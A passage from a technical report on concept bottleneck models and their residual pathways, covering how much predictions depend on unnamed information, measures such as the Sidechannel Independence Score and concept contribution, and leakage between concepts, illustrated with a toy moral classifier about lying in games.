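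Training would favour B over A because cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, keeps falling as a correct verdict becomes more confident. The loss averaged over all cases is 0.31 with A and 0.08 with B, though a penalty on large weights would narrow the difference. So a residual that changes 10% of the verdicts may still carry the information for all of them.

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes the hybrid as a single linear layer that takes both the concept values and the full activations as input. If an engineer fits all of that layer's weights at once, rather than fitting the concept weights first, the layer can rely on the activations alone. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) instead reconstructs each image's embedding from a few concepts and trains the label predictor on the reconstruction. In that method, the remainder contains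 only what the concepts cannot reconstruct, but the label predictor never receives it.

### How much accuracy the hybrid recovers

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the method on six image tasks. The networks are old by now, but the pattern is still informative.

| Task | Measure | Original model | Bottleneck | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (10 kinds of object) | accuracy | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
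| CIFAR100 (100 kinds of object) | accuracy | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| COCO-Stuff (objects in scenes) | mean average precision | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| CUB (200 bird species) | accuracy | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | AUROC | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | AUROC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

Eight concepts from a dermatology checklist were nearly enough for the task on HAM10000, but with 170 general visual concepts on CIFAR100, the bottleneck lost 18 percentage points, of which the hybrid recovered 16. Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that the bottleneck also matched the original model on ISIC, but its AUROC (the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen malignant lesion above a randomly chosen benign one) was well below the original's, at 0.736 against 0.821.

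The hybrid's accuracy is almost no evidence of the concepts' quality, and the bottleneck's accuracy is more informative. Concept values are linear in the embedding and *g* is linear in the concept values, so the bottleneck's score is a linear function of the embedding, and it remains one when *r* is added. For the CIFAR, COCO-Stuff and ISIC tasks, the "original model" in the table is also a linear classifier on the embedding. If the hybrid adds the two scores before converting them to probabilities, it can reproduce the original model exactly, because *r* can supply the difference between the original model's weights and the bottleneck's. This would work for any vocabulary, including one made of random directions.

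The gap between the bottleneck and the original model, which the residual helps cover, depends heavily on the list of concepts and the source of their vectors. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues replaced the 170 concepts with 527 concepts named in text, the CIFAR100 bottleneck's accuracy rose from 0.520 to 0.600, and the hybrid reached 0.691. The embedding and labels were unchanged, but the bottleneck's gap to the original model shrank by over two-fifths, from 0.181 to 0.101.

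Covering more of the embedding does not seem to be the only reason the longer list helped. On CIFAR10, the text vocabulary closed half the gap (0.777 to 0.833, against 0.888) with 206 concepts, not many more than 170. The words themselves are a more serious concern, because the ConceptNet search also returned the category each class belongs to, such as "canine" for "dog". CIFAR10 has no other canines, so that concept is nearly another name for the label.

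Text vectors also depend on what the text encoder has learned. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found CLIP less reliable for specialised concepts such as blue-whitish veils than for everyday ones such as "red" or "thorns". Even for a common word like "betrayal", the vector might pick out stories in a certain tone rather than betrayals.

The post-hoc method saves a lot of annotation. On the bird dataset, a jointly trained concept bottleneck model with the same frozen backbone reached an accuracy of 0.629, compared with 0.588 for the post-hoc bottleneck, but it needed about twenty times as many annotations to reach similar accuracy.

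### Where the residual changes the prediction

Yuksekgonul and colleagues checked whether *r* overrides the bottleneck. They grouped CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 test images by the bottleneck's confidence and counted how often the hybrid gave the same label. The two agreed on most images where the bottleneck was confident, which were also the images it tended to get right. The hybrid mostly changed uncertain predictions that were likely to be wrong. Yuksekgonul and colleagues state that every change corrected a mistake. They also found that the hybrid altered the model's confidence less where the bottleneck was already confident.

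This is good evidence that the residual does little damage, but weaker evidence about what it contains. Any residual that raises accuracy must correct more mistakes than it introduces. In the lying example, A and B change the same verdicts, all of which were wrong, so both would pass this part of the check. The confidence result does not separate them well either, because a probability already close to 1 can rise only slightly, however large a number *r* adds.

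Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that the residual may dominate when the bottleneck is insufficient, and suggest that future work limit it explicitly. They also note that although the hybrid has the same concept weights as the bottleneck, a concept's net effect may differ once *r* is added. An auditor of a hybrid moral classifier might see a large weight on "lie" without knowing that *r* largely cancels its effect.

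In their editing experiments, they trained classifiers on data with a misleading regularity, such as pictures of tables that always had a dog in them, and tested them on pictures without it. To edit a classifier, they set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero and rescaled the remaining weights. Over ten such scenarios, this raised accuracy by 9.3 percentage points for the bottleneck but only 5.8 for the hybrid, whose residual could still respond to the dog. In a separate study, 30 volunteers chose which concepts to delete, and the gains were nearly equal, at 9.9 points for the bottleneck and 9.4 for the hybrid. The residual therefore makes edits less effective, but how much depends on the task and the vocabulary.

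### What the extra route carries in other designs

In the hybrid, the residual pathway produces a single number that is added to the score for a label. Debot and Marra place the hybrid in a common scheme with several other models, which differ in what the pathway delivers to the label predictor. Engineers build such pathways to recover accuracy, and they hope to keep the named concepts free of other information. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) reports the view that a bottleneck too narrow for its task forces the named units to encode other information, and that a wider one might make this unnecessary.

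The most direct way to widen a bottleneck is to add free units, which have no name, and let training decide what they represent. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark et al., 2021) tested this on artificial data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the label was positive if at least two were present. The model received labels for two of the concepts and had one free unit that could have learned the third, but the unit did not do so reliably. Its average AUROC in predicting the missing concept was 0.4, with a spread of 0.4 across runs, and it sometimes contained information about the two named concepts instead.

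The average somewhat overstates the failure. An unlabelled unit can take either high or low values when a concept is present, so an AUROC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, and the large spread suggests that the unit tracked the missing concept in some runs. But someone who has only the trained model can't tell whether it came from one of those runs. In a moral classifier, a free unit added to a vocabulary that lacks G might represent games, a mixture of games and lies, or something else that happens to fit the verdicts.

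**Unnamed concepts and changing weights.** Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, use a longer list of unnamed concepts and also let the weights depend on the input. Their score is

f(x) = **θ**(x) · **c**(x),

where **c**(x) contains the named and unnamed concept values and **θ**(x) contains a weight for each, which the network computes afresh for every input. On the bird photographs, 144 unnamed concepts beside the 112 named ones lowered the error from 19.9% to 17.7%. With only 16 unnamed concepts, the error was 18.3%, so most of the gain did not need a long list. It may not have needed unnamed concepts at all, since the comparison model also lacked the changing weights.

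In the lying example, a model whose weights can change from case to case could get every case right with L as its only concept, by giving L a weight of +1 outside games and −1 inside them. The explanation for a bluff would correctly show that lying counted in the act's favour, but not that the game was the reason. The information about games would be in the weights, and no concept name would refer to it.

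Sawada and Nakamura motivate their design by claiming that people base decisions on implicit knowledge, or know-how, as well as on the concepts they verbalise. They assume that the unnamed concepts correspond to implicit knowledge because nobody has labelled them. This comes close to the suggestion that a residual pathway contains what McDowell's kind person knows. But their experiments test accuracy on birds and driving scenes, not this assumption, and a feature may be unlabelled only because nobody has got round to naming it.

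The side channel of Havasi and colleagues carries only binary values, 20 for the hospital records and 100 for the birds. Adding more brought no significant improvement. The label predictor also receives the named concepts as binary values, so it cannot pick up extra information from small differences in their probabilities.

Even a side channel restricted to binary values can carry enough information to determine the label. Identifying one of 200 bird species takes about 7.6 bits, and 100 binary variables can carry up to 100 bits. A single variable could encode a permissible-or-wrong verdict. Even so, Havasi and colleagues found that correcting named concepts worked as well in the hospital model with a side channel as in a model trained on the full vocabulary, and nearly as well in the bird model. This may be because their training procedure fits the label predictor on the true concept values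 together with the side channel, so the predictor has learned to use correct concepts before anyone intervenes.

**Vectors attached to names.** Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, avoid separate unnamed units. For each named concept, their model computes two vectors from the input, **c**⁺ for when the concept is present and **c**⁻ for when it is absent, along with a probability p that it is present. The label predictor receives the mixture

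p · **c**⁺ + (1 − p) · **c**⁻.

A person intervenes by setting p to 1 or 0, which passes on only one of the two vectors. During training, the researchers made these corrections at random for a quarter of the concepts, so that the label predictor would learn to use them.

They compared this design with one that puts the same amount of extra capacity into free units. Correcting concepts strongly affected the accuracy of the concept embedding model but had little effect on that of the model with free units. They also trained both models on 28 of the bird concepts and used a linear model to predict the remaining concepts from each bottleneck. The linear model's accuracy was 94.3% with the concept embeddings and 91.8% with the free units.

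The extra capacity attached to a concept's name can carry information beyond what the name means. The network computes **c**⁺ for "lie" from the whole input, so that vector can differ between a bluff and a fraud. The user would then see the same explanation in both cases (lie: present) but different verdicts. Debot and Marra therefore count these vectors as a side channel. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that their model tolerated a few deliberately wrong corrections, and they suggest that even the vector for the wrong concept value carries information about the label. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that extra information of this kind is not always undesirable. That may be true for a bird classifier that people mainly want to correct. But if the aim is to find out whether a list of moral concepts accounts for a verdict, the extra information counts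 against the list wherever it is stored.

More recent designs try to control the residual pathway. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) proposed three ways to reduce the information it shares with the named concepts. According to *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), another method tries to match residual directions to further named concepts, while the paper's own model updates the residual when a person corrects a concept. In most earlier designs, such a correction leaves the residual unchanged, which is the problem Koh and colleagues foresaw with the bone spur.

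## Measuring how far predictions depend on the residual

A model that updates its residual after a correction still has a residual, and its accuracy does not show how much its predictions depend on that residual. One test is to switch the residual off and count the predictions that change. Another is to correct the named concepts and check whether the predictions change accordingly. Researchers now use both tests, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

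### Switching the residual off

In the common scheme that Debot and Marra use for these models, the label predictor receives the concept values c together with a residual z, both computed from the input x. In terms of probabilities, with y for the label,

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z),

where the sum runs over all values of c and z. This is the model's ordinary operation, or default mode. In bottleneck mode, a fixed distribution p(z) takes the place of p(z | x). The label predictor still receives a residual value, but that value has nothing to do with the case at hand, so only the concepts can make the prediction differ between inputs.

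The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs on which the two modes give the same label:

SIS = P( label in default mode = label in bottleneck mode ).

In the example of lying in a game, suppose the vocabulary contains only L and a residual corrects the verdicts on games. Default mode then classifies every case correctly, while bottleneck mode classifies every lie as wrong and every truthful act as permissible. The two modes disagree on the 10% of cases that involve games, so the SIS is 0.90.

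The completeness score of Yeh and colleagues was 0.80 for the same vocabulary because it subtracts the accuracy of random guessing, which the SIS does not do. This difference matters when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose a moral classifier labels 95% of everyday acts permissible and its label predictor does not use the concepts. If bottleneck mode returns "permissible" for everything, the SIS is still 0.95.

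The SIS also differs from the information-based completeness score, C, of Havasi and colleagues. Debot and Marra imagine a model whose concepts contain all the information relevant to the task, but whose label predictor gives every concept a weight of zero and relies on a single unnamed unit that encodes the answer. The vocabulary is complete, so C is 1, yet the concepts have no effect on the prediction. If the model in the lying example had the vocabulary L and G and this flaw, it would give every case the same verdict in bottleneck mode, and its SIS would be 0.50.

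Bottleneck mode needs a substitute for the residual. By default, Debot and Marra average p(z | x) over the training data, which they simplify to the average embedding for models whose residual is an embedding. An average of thousands of embeddings may not resemble any of them, and a label predictor that is itself a neural network may respond to it unpredictably. Some labels could then change because the substitute is unusual rather than because the model has lost information. Debot and Marra's alternative is to learn the substitute during training.

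### A confidence interval that is too narrow

Any SIS computed from a finite test set is an estimate. Debot and Marra bound its error with Hoeffding's inequality, which for n independent test cases gives

P( |estimate − true SIS| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

They illustrate it with an estimate of 60% from 1,000 cases, for which they print a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%. Their formula gives a wider one. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε yields

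ε = √( ln 40 / 2n ) = √( 3.689 / 2000 ) ≈ 0.043,

so the interval runs from about 55.7% to 64.3%. A margin of two points would take about 4,600 cases. Hoeffding's bound is cautious, but even the usual normal approximation gives a margin of three points.

The slip makes little difference for a dataset of 200,000 photographs. It would matter for a moral classifier, whose test set may be small because hand-written moral cases are expensive. With 200 cases, the bound allows an error of almost ten percentage points in either direction.

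### Penalising reliance on the residual

Debot and Marra's main experiments used CelebA, a collection of 200,000 celebrity photographs annotated with attributes such as blond hair and beards. They took "male", "young" and "attractive" out of the vocabulary and made them the labels. (The last of these is itself an evaluation, which brings the task a little closer to moral judgment than identifying birds.)

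They compared five designs, including concept embedding models and a simple model in which one linear layer receives both the concepts and some unnamed units. Models trained for accuracy alone had a low SIS, even on a digit-addition task whose concepts were sufficient for prediction.

To raise the score, they added a penalty to the training objective. Training then maximises

log p(y | c, x) + α · log p(c | x) − β · D(default, bottleneck),

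averaged over the training examples. The first term rewards correct labels and the second rewards correct concepts. D measures how far apart the two modes' predicted probabilities are, and β sets how much that distance counts. Debot and Marra tried values of β from 0 to 5.

The penalty raised the SIS substantially, and the models also responded more strongly to corrections of their concepts. Two existing techniques had smaller effects on the SIS. One deletes the residual at random during training, and the other separately trains the concept part of the model to predict the label.

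The penalty reduced the linear model's accuracy only slightly. The most accurate version with the penalty scored 84.75%, against 84.94% without it. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights for "young" belonged to unnamed units, whereas with it the large weights belonged to attributes such as grey hair. However, the size of a weight is only a rough guide to how much predictions depend on a unit, because a network can double an unnamed unit's values and halve its weight without changing any prediction.

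Debot and Marra tried many settings and compared the most accurate model of each kind, so the 0.19-point loss in accuracy is for the most accurate penalised model, which need not be the one with the highest SIS. The comparison of SIS values also somewhat favours the penalised models. They learned their substitute residual in training, so their label predictors had already been fitted to bottleneck mode, while the other models were given an average they had not been trained with.

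The penalty can also make a model less accurate, as the lying example shows. If the vocabulary contains only L, no model can both classify games correctly and match its own bottleneck-mode predictions. With a large enough β, training produces a model that matches those predictions but misclassifies every game, so its accuracy falls to 90% while its SIS rises to 1. If games were 1% of all cases, accuracy would fall by only one percentage point, and a developer might consider the higher SIS worth that loss.

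An SIS of 1 can mean either that the concepts are sufficient or that training has removed the model's ability to judge the cases where they are not. To tell which, a developer has to look at the verdicts that the penalty changed.

### Correcting the concepts

Residual A from the previous section is zero outside games, and residual B encodes the full verdict. Both average zero over all cases, so replacing either with its average leaves only the bottleneck's scores, and both models have an SIS of 0.90.

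Concept interventions distinguish them. The table shows the effect of reversing the value of L while leaving the residual unchanged. As before, the bottleneck contributes +1 for a lie and −1 for a truthful act, and a positive total means "wrong".

| Case | L changed to | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lie, no game | present | −1 → +1 | −3 → −1 |
| Lie, no game | absent | +1 → −1 | +3 → +1 |
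| No lie, game | present | +1 → +3 | +1 → +3 |
| Lie, game | absent | −1 → −3 | −1 → −3 |

With residual A, the verdict follows the change in every case outside games. With residual B, it never changes, so correcting a mistaken "lie" does not affect the verdict. Neither model responds correctly inside games, where reversing L should reverse the verdict.

Marcou and colleagues designed their model, Res-SCBM, so that the residual would change when a person corrects a concept. Each concept and residual unit has a logit, which is a score that a standard function converts into a probability. For each input, the network computes the means and covariances of a joint Gaussian distribution over these logits. It then samples a present-or-absent value for each concept and residual unit and passes these values to a linear label predictor.

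Suppose a person corrects all the concepts. If **μ**_c and **μ**_r are the mean logits of the concepts and the residual, and **z**_c holds the corrected concept logits, the residual's mean becomes

**μ**_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (**z**_c − **μ**_c),

where Σ_cc contains the covariances among the concepts and Σ_rc those between residual and concepts. This is the standard formula for updating one part of a Gaussian after learning another.

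Suppose a moral classifier has one concept and one unnamed residual unit. The classifier wrongly detects a lie, with a logit of 2, and the residual unit partly duplicates this detection, with a logit of 1.5. Both logits have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. A person marks the lie as absent, which sets the concept's logit to −2. The residual unit's mean logit then falls to 1.5 + 0.8 × (−2 − 2) = −1.7, so the unit goes from probably on to probably off.

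Correcting a concept does not move the residual if the covariance between them is zero. This covariance describes the model's uncertainty about a single input, so a residual unit could duplicate a concept across the whole dataset, with both means rising and falling together, and still have almost no covariance with it for any given input. Marcou and colleagues acknowledge that a correction would then hardly affect the residual.

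They therefore also added an intervention loss. During training, they replaced all the predicted concepts with their true values, updated the residual by the formula above, and penalised the model if it still got the label wrong. This discourages the label predictor from ignoring the concepts, which is what happens with residual B.

A stress test on bird photographs shows how much the intervention loss matters, using a vocabulary of 22 concepts and a residual of either 20 or 500 units. With 20 units, accuracy rose as the researchers corrected more concepts, with or without the intervention loss. With 500 units, accuracy barely changed without the loss, but adding it made the large residual do about as well as the small one. The models detected concepts about equally well throughout, so the difference came from how much the corrected concepts influenced the label.

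This test is limited because the intervention loss trains the model on the same situation that the test creates. The model may respond well to corrections while its uncorrected predictions still depend heavily on the residual. Debot and Marra make a similar point about interventions in general. Extra information that leaves corrections effective is called benign leakage.

### Detector errors and missing concepts

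A residual may improve accuracy by supplying information the vocabulary lacks or by correcting the concept detectors' mistakes. Marcou and colleagues also fitted a linear rule to the true concept values, so their results make it possible to separate these two effects.

The experiments used cut-down versions of two datasets. CUB-Incomplete keeps all 200 bird species but only 22 of the 112 attributes. AwA2-Incomplete has photographs of 50 kinds of animal and keeps nine of the 85 attributes: black, grey, stripes, hairless, flippers, paws, plains, fierce and solitary. In the table, the "hard bottleneck" is a model that passes only present-or-absent concept values to the label predictor.

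| Model | CUB-Incomplete | AwA2-Incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Hard bottleneck | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Res-SCBM | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Linear rule on the true concept values | 84.9% | 76.2% |

On the birds, the 22 concepts are enough for 84.9% accuracy when their values are correct. The hard bottleneck loses 37 points because its detectors get the values wrong and only about 15 because concepts are missing. The residual adds 20 points, but correct concept values would add more without it.

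Using a linear rule accounts for little of those 15 points. In both datasets, all photographs of a species have the same annotations. A linear rule with a separate score for each species can pick out any combination of present-or-absent values, so it can identify every species whose combination is unique. The remaining errors come almost entirely from species that share a combination, and telling those species apart would require more concepts.

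Some of the rest may not strictly be "detector error", since a photograph may not show the annotated feature. Small errors also add up. A detector that is right 97% of the time on each of 22 concepts, with independent errors, gets all 22 right for only 51% of birds.

For the animals, the proportions are reversed. Detector errors lower the hard bottleneck's score by 8 points, and the missing concepts lower it by about 24. Res-SCBM beats the rule applied to the true concept values by more than 15 points, which it could do only by using information that the nine concepts lack.

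On the bird data, the residual contains something that the vocabulary lacks, and it adds at least five points of accuracy. When Marcou and colleagues corrected all 22 concepts, leaving no detector errors to repair, Res-SCBM's accuracy rose above 90%, which is more than the true concepts achieve alone. Its 20-point gain over the hard bottleneck is less informative. Without the corrections, Res-SCBM scores below the rule applied to true concept values, so the whole gain could come from repairing detector errors. For instance, a half-hidden wing pattern might leave a trace in the residual even when the detector reports it as absent.

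A residual can also cause wrong predictions. With the full set of animal attributes, the true concept values always identify the animal, but Res-SCBM's accuracy stayed below 100% even after the researchers corrected every concept.

The SIS mixes the two sources of error. Suppose the detector for L is wrong about one act in ten, both inside and outside games. The bottleneck then misjudges 9% of all cases because it wrongly detects whether someone lied outside a game, and another 9% because it correctly detects whether someone lied in a game but applies the wrong rule. In the remaining 1%, a detection error inside a game happens to produce the right verdict. A residual that corrects every misjudgment would give an SIS of 0.82, but half of its corrections would fix detector errors rather than gaps in the vocabulary.

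Anyone who wants to know what a list of moral concepts misses should first have people supply the correct concept values for the test cases, then see which verdicts the best rule based on those values still gets wrong.

### A language model with named concepts

The models discussed so far choose from a fixed set of labels. A language model chooses the next word, or part of a word, from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, and few people would expect a short list of concepts to be enough for that. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, Guide Labs' language model with eight billion parameters. It has more than 33,000 named concepts, which an automated pipeline extracted from millions of documents, and about three times as many unnamed ones.

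Just before the layer that scores possible words, the model splits its hidden state **h** (its internal representation at that position in the text) into three parts:

**h** = **k** + **u** + **ε**.

Here **k** is a weighted sum of directions for the known concepts, **u** is a weighted sum of directions for the unknown concepts, and **ε** is the remainder. The final layer is linear, so the score of each possible word is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts.

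The remainder is defined as whatever the known and unknown concepts leave over, so the three parts always add up to the original hidden state. In the finished model, the final layer therefore receives the same input it would have received without the split. Any pressure to use the concepts comes from training. Madsen and colleagues randomly dropped the remainder during training so that the model would not rely on it, and trained the unknown concepts to cover whatever the known ones did not.

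They then measured what they call concept contribution. For a word y whose row of weights in the final layer is **W**_y, it is

( |**k** · **W**_y| + |**u** · **W**_y| ) / ( |**k** · **W**_y| + |**u** · **W**_y| + |**ε** · **W**_y| ),

averaged over many predictions. Steerling-8B scored 0.876, which leaves 0.124 for the remainder.

The measure's name is misleading because unknown concepts count towards the score. These are directions that the model learned in training and nobody labelled, and for other models this report counts such directions as part of the residual. Three hypothetical cases show how little we can learn about the named concepts from the score.

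| Known concepts | Unknown concepts | Remainder | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| +8 | +1 | +1 | 0.90 |
| 0 | +9 | +1 | 0.90 |
| +5 | −4 | +1 | 0.90 |

In the middle row, the named concepts contribute nothing. In the bottom row, the known and unknown contributions largely cancel, so the word's total score is 2, and half of that comes from the remainder. Given only a score of 0.876, the named concepts' share could be anywhere from zero to 0.876.

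Concept contribution also differs from the SIS in that it measures the size of contributions to a word's score, while the SIS measures changes in the final choice. When two words have nearly equal scores, a small remainder can determine which one is predicted. Conversely, a part of the hidden state that adds the same large amount to every word's score counts as a large contribution but does not affect the prediction.

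Deleting the remainder makes the score perfect, because the fraction then equals 1 by construction. When Madsen and colleagues tried this, the model lost so much capability that they kept the remainder. Over 130,000 concepts, most of them unnamed, were therefore not enough to replace it.

That does not make the remainder's content hard to name. To save memory, the engineers compressed the unknown concepts so that together they can move the hidden state in only 256 independent directions. Like the residuals of the bird models, the remainder combines missing concepts with every error in estimating how strongly a concept is present.

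Madsen and colleagues also tested something like a concept intervention by adding a concept's direction to the hidden state and having another language model judge the resulting text. In a late pretraining checkpoint, this brought out the intended concept slightly more than a written instruction did (1.07 against 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 2), but the text was much less fluent (0.97 against 1.59). Roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the intervention was. Concept contribution reached about 0.85 by the end of pretraining, so a high share for the concept module did not guarantee that people could control the model through it. The researchers attributed the problem to the absence of such interventions in pretraining and added a training phase that included them.

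### Outside tests of the same idea

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) independently examined how many concepts are needed to account for the changes in Steerling-8B's final hidden state when its inputs change slightly. Their measure is 0 if every such change runs through the chosen concepts and 1 if none does. It fell below 0.1 with about 500, or 1.5%, of the named concepts.

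They concluded that the model's predictions depend almost entirely on those 500 concepts, but they had left the unnamed concepts out of the calculation. The result shows that a small fraction of the named concepts accounts for most of the effect that named concepts have on predictions. It does not show how much predictions depend on named concepts compared with unnamed ones, and neither does concept contribution.

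Even 500 concepts are too many for a person to check for each word. When Barbiero and colleagues kept only the 16 most active, the predictions got worse.

They also trained several small language models on simple children's stories, using 623 concepts, and these models allow a cleaner comparison. A pure concept bottleneck had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model of similar size. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. Adding a residual closed most of the gap.

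Barbiero and colleagues then changed concept values and measured the effect on the next word. An unconstrained residual made the model more fluent but reduced this effect to about a third of what it was in the pure bottleneck.

Their own design avoids much of this loss. It trains the concept part on that part's own prediction error, and training the residual cannot alter the concept part. Deleting the residual afterwards therefore leaves the same concept model that separate training would have produced, much as deleting the residual predictor from a post-hoc hybrid restores the bottleneck. Another part of the training objective encourages the residual's contribution to stay the same when someone changes a concept. Changing a concept in this model had about twice the effect it had with the unconstrained residual, and the effect was the same with the residual on or off.

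Yet the same model depended heavily on its residual for fluency. With the residual off, its perplexity was close to the pure bottleneck's. So a model can respond to its named concepts almost as well as a bottleneck does and still depend on the residual for much of its output.

A small Steerling-style model showed the weakest effect. The comparison is not quite fair, because Barbiero and colleagues intervened on this model by adding directions to its early layers, but changed the concept values directly in the others. When they looked only at words associated with a given concept, this model responded strongly.

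### What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

Most language models have no built-in concepts. Researchers who want to find some often train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned dictionary. The sum rarely matches the activation exactly:

**h** = Σ aᵢ **d**ᵢ + **e**,

where **d**ᵢ is a direction from the dictionary, aᵢ is its strength in this activation, and **e** is the reconstruction error. The error plays the part of Steerling's remainder. But people name the dictionary's directions only afterwards, if they can, so the error understates how much of the activation lacks a name.

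The simplest way to report the reconstruction error is as a share of the activation's variance. Another way is to feed the reconstruction back into the model and measure how much worse its predictions become. The second measure resembles the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues, who also passed a reconstructed activation through the network's upper layers.

The two measures can differ widely. Suppose a layer of the lying-in-a-game classifier contains two numbers, one for L and one for G, each +1 when the feature is present and −1 when it is absent. A dictionary contains L but not G, so its reconstruction replaces G with its average value. If games are 1% of cases, the variance of G is 4 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.04 and that of L is 1, so the error is about 4% of the total variance. But the reconstruction removes all information about games, so the classifier can no longer treat them differently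 from other cases.

Attribution graphs use similar dictionaries to trace how a model arrives at a particular output. The nodes stand for active features, and the links show how strongly each feature influences others. Since the features do not reproduce the model's computation exactly, the graph also contains error nodes, which supply the difference. An error node can influence later features, but the graph doesn't trace where its own value came from, so a path traced back to an error node ends there.

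Barbiero and colleagues criticise both techniques for describing part of a model's computation without making the model use that part. Accuracy falls when researchers force predictions through the extracted features alone. In a language model asked for a moral verdict, a large contribution from error nodes could come from an unnamed consideration, a named one that the dictionary reconstructs badly, or an ordinary fact about grammar.

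## Leakage between named concepts and the residual

Switching off a residual shows what the named concepts can do alone only if their values encode nothing but those concepts. Often the values also carry other information, which researchers call leakage. A residual can cause a similar confusion when it duplicates information the named concepts already supply.

### A probability with the answer in its decimals

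Suppose the lying-in-a-game classifier has L (lying) as its only named concept and no residual pathway. The concept detector outputs the probability of a lie, and training has produced these values.

| Case | Value for "lie" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No lie, no game | 0.10 | permissible |
| Lie, no game | 0.91 | wrong |
| No lie, game | 0.11 | wrong |
| Lie, game | 0.90 | permissible |

Rounded to one decimal place, the detector's score is 0.9 for every lie and 0.1 for every truthful act, so it separates the two perfectly. The second decimal is 1 when the act is wrong and 0 when it is permissible. A flexible label predictor can use that digit to classify every act correctly, but a user sees almost the same explanation ("lie: about 90%") for a fraud scored 0.91 and a bluff scored 0.90.

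A linear label predictor can't isolate the second decimal of a single concept's value, but it can do so by combining the values of two concepts. Suppose the vocabulary also contains "false statement", with clean values of 0.90 and 0.10. Subtracting this value from the one for "lie" leaves 0.01 for wrong acts and 0 for permissible ones. With a large enough weight on that difference, the predictor can base its verdict on it.

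Concept interventions then become unreliable. A reviewer agrees that a bluff is a lie and sets the value of the lie concept to 1. If the label predictor treats 1 like 0.91, the nearest value in its training data, the verdict changes from "permissible" to "wrong", even though the reviewer only confirmed a correct detection.

Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that continuous concept values let a label predictor exploit information about the task or about other concepts. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, they also found that leakage was weaker when values were restricted to 0 and 1. Even then, the pattern of a detector's mistakes can carry information. Margeloiu and colleagues examined which parts of an input influence each concept detector that same year, according to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. They found that a detector can be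 accurate without relying only on features specific to its concept.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why accuracy is a poor guide to leakage. The researchers trained two bottleneck models on pictures of coloured shapes, and both got essentially every concept and label right. The models differed only in how much weight training gave to concept accuracy, with one giving it a tenth of the weight used in the other. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concept values with the true ones, one model stayed accurate and the other lost about 67 percentage points of accuracy.

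### Two measures and where they disagree

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* defines leakage as the information that the predicted concepts ĉ give about the label y once the true concepts c are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Here H is the remaining uncertainty, in bits. To estimate the leakage, the researchers train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together. They then take the difference between the two classifiers' average log losses.

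In the example, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the verdict remain once we know L. The second decimal removes all of it, so leakage is 0.47 bits, the maximum possible here. The predicted concepts are computed from the input, so they can't contain more information about the verdict than the input does.

On artificial data with controlled amounts of leakage, the estimate mostly changed as expected, but it depended on the type of classifier. Boosted decision trees gave the steadiest results. The true quantity cannot be negative, but random forests often gave negative estimates, which can occur when the second classifier predicts worse than the first despite having more information. The researchers did not test the measure on real data.

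Parisini and colleagues use two scores. The concepts-task score compares how much a predicted concept value reveals about the label with how much the true concept does:

CTL_i = max( 0, [ I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y) ] / H(y) ).

The interconcept score compares pairs of concepts in the same way:

ICL_ij = max( 0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i) H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j) / √(H(c_i) H(c_j)) ).

Subtracting the second term matters because the concepts themselves often occur together. If most insults are also lies, the outputs of the two detectors should be related too, and only dependence beyond that between the concepts counts as leakage.

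The conditional measure and the concepts-task score can give very different results for the same detector.

| Vocabulary | What the value for "lie" contains | I(y; ĉ \| c) | CTL for "lie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | L, with the verdict in the second decimal | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| L and G | L, with the verdict in the second decimal | 0 | 0.47 |
| L | only whether the act is in a game | 0.47 | 0 |

In the middle row, the true values of L and G already determine the verdict, so the second decimal adds no information about it. The conditional measure is therefore zero for any complete vocabulary, even if the individual values are badly contaminated. In the bottom row, the detector for "lie" has learned the wrong concept. Games alone give no information about the verdict, so the concepts-task score is zero, and Parisini and colleagues would describe this as poor concept learning rather than leakage.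 An auditor would need both measures and the detector's accuracy.

To validate their scores, Parisini and colleagues compared them with the accuracy that models lost to leakage when all concepts were corrected. Across eight test settings, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for the concepts-task score and from −0.06 to 0.82 for an earlier score. This is encouraging, but they point out a weakness in the benchmark. Although a poor response to corrections shows that leakage has occurred, a good response does not rule it out.

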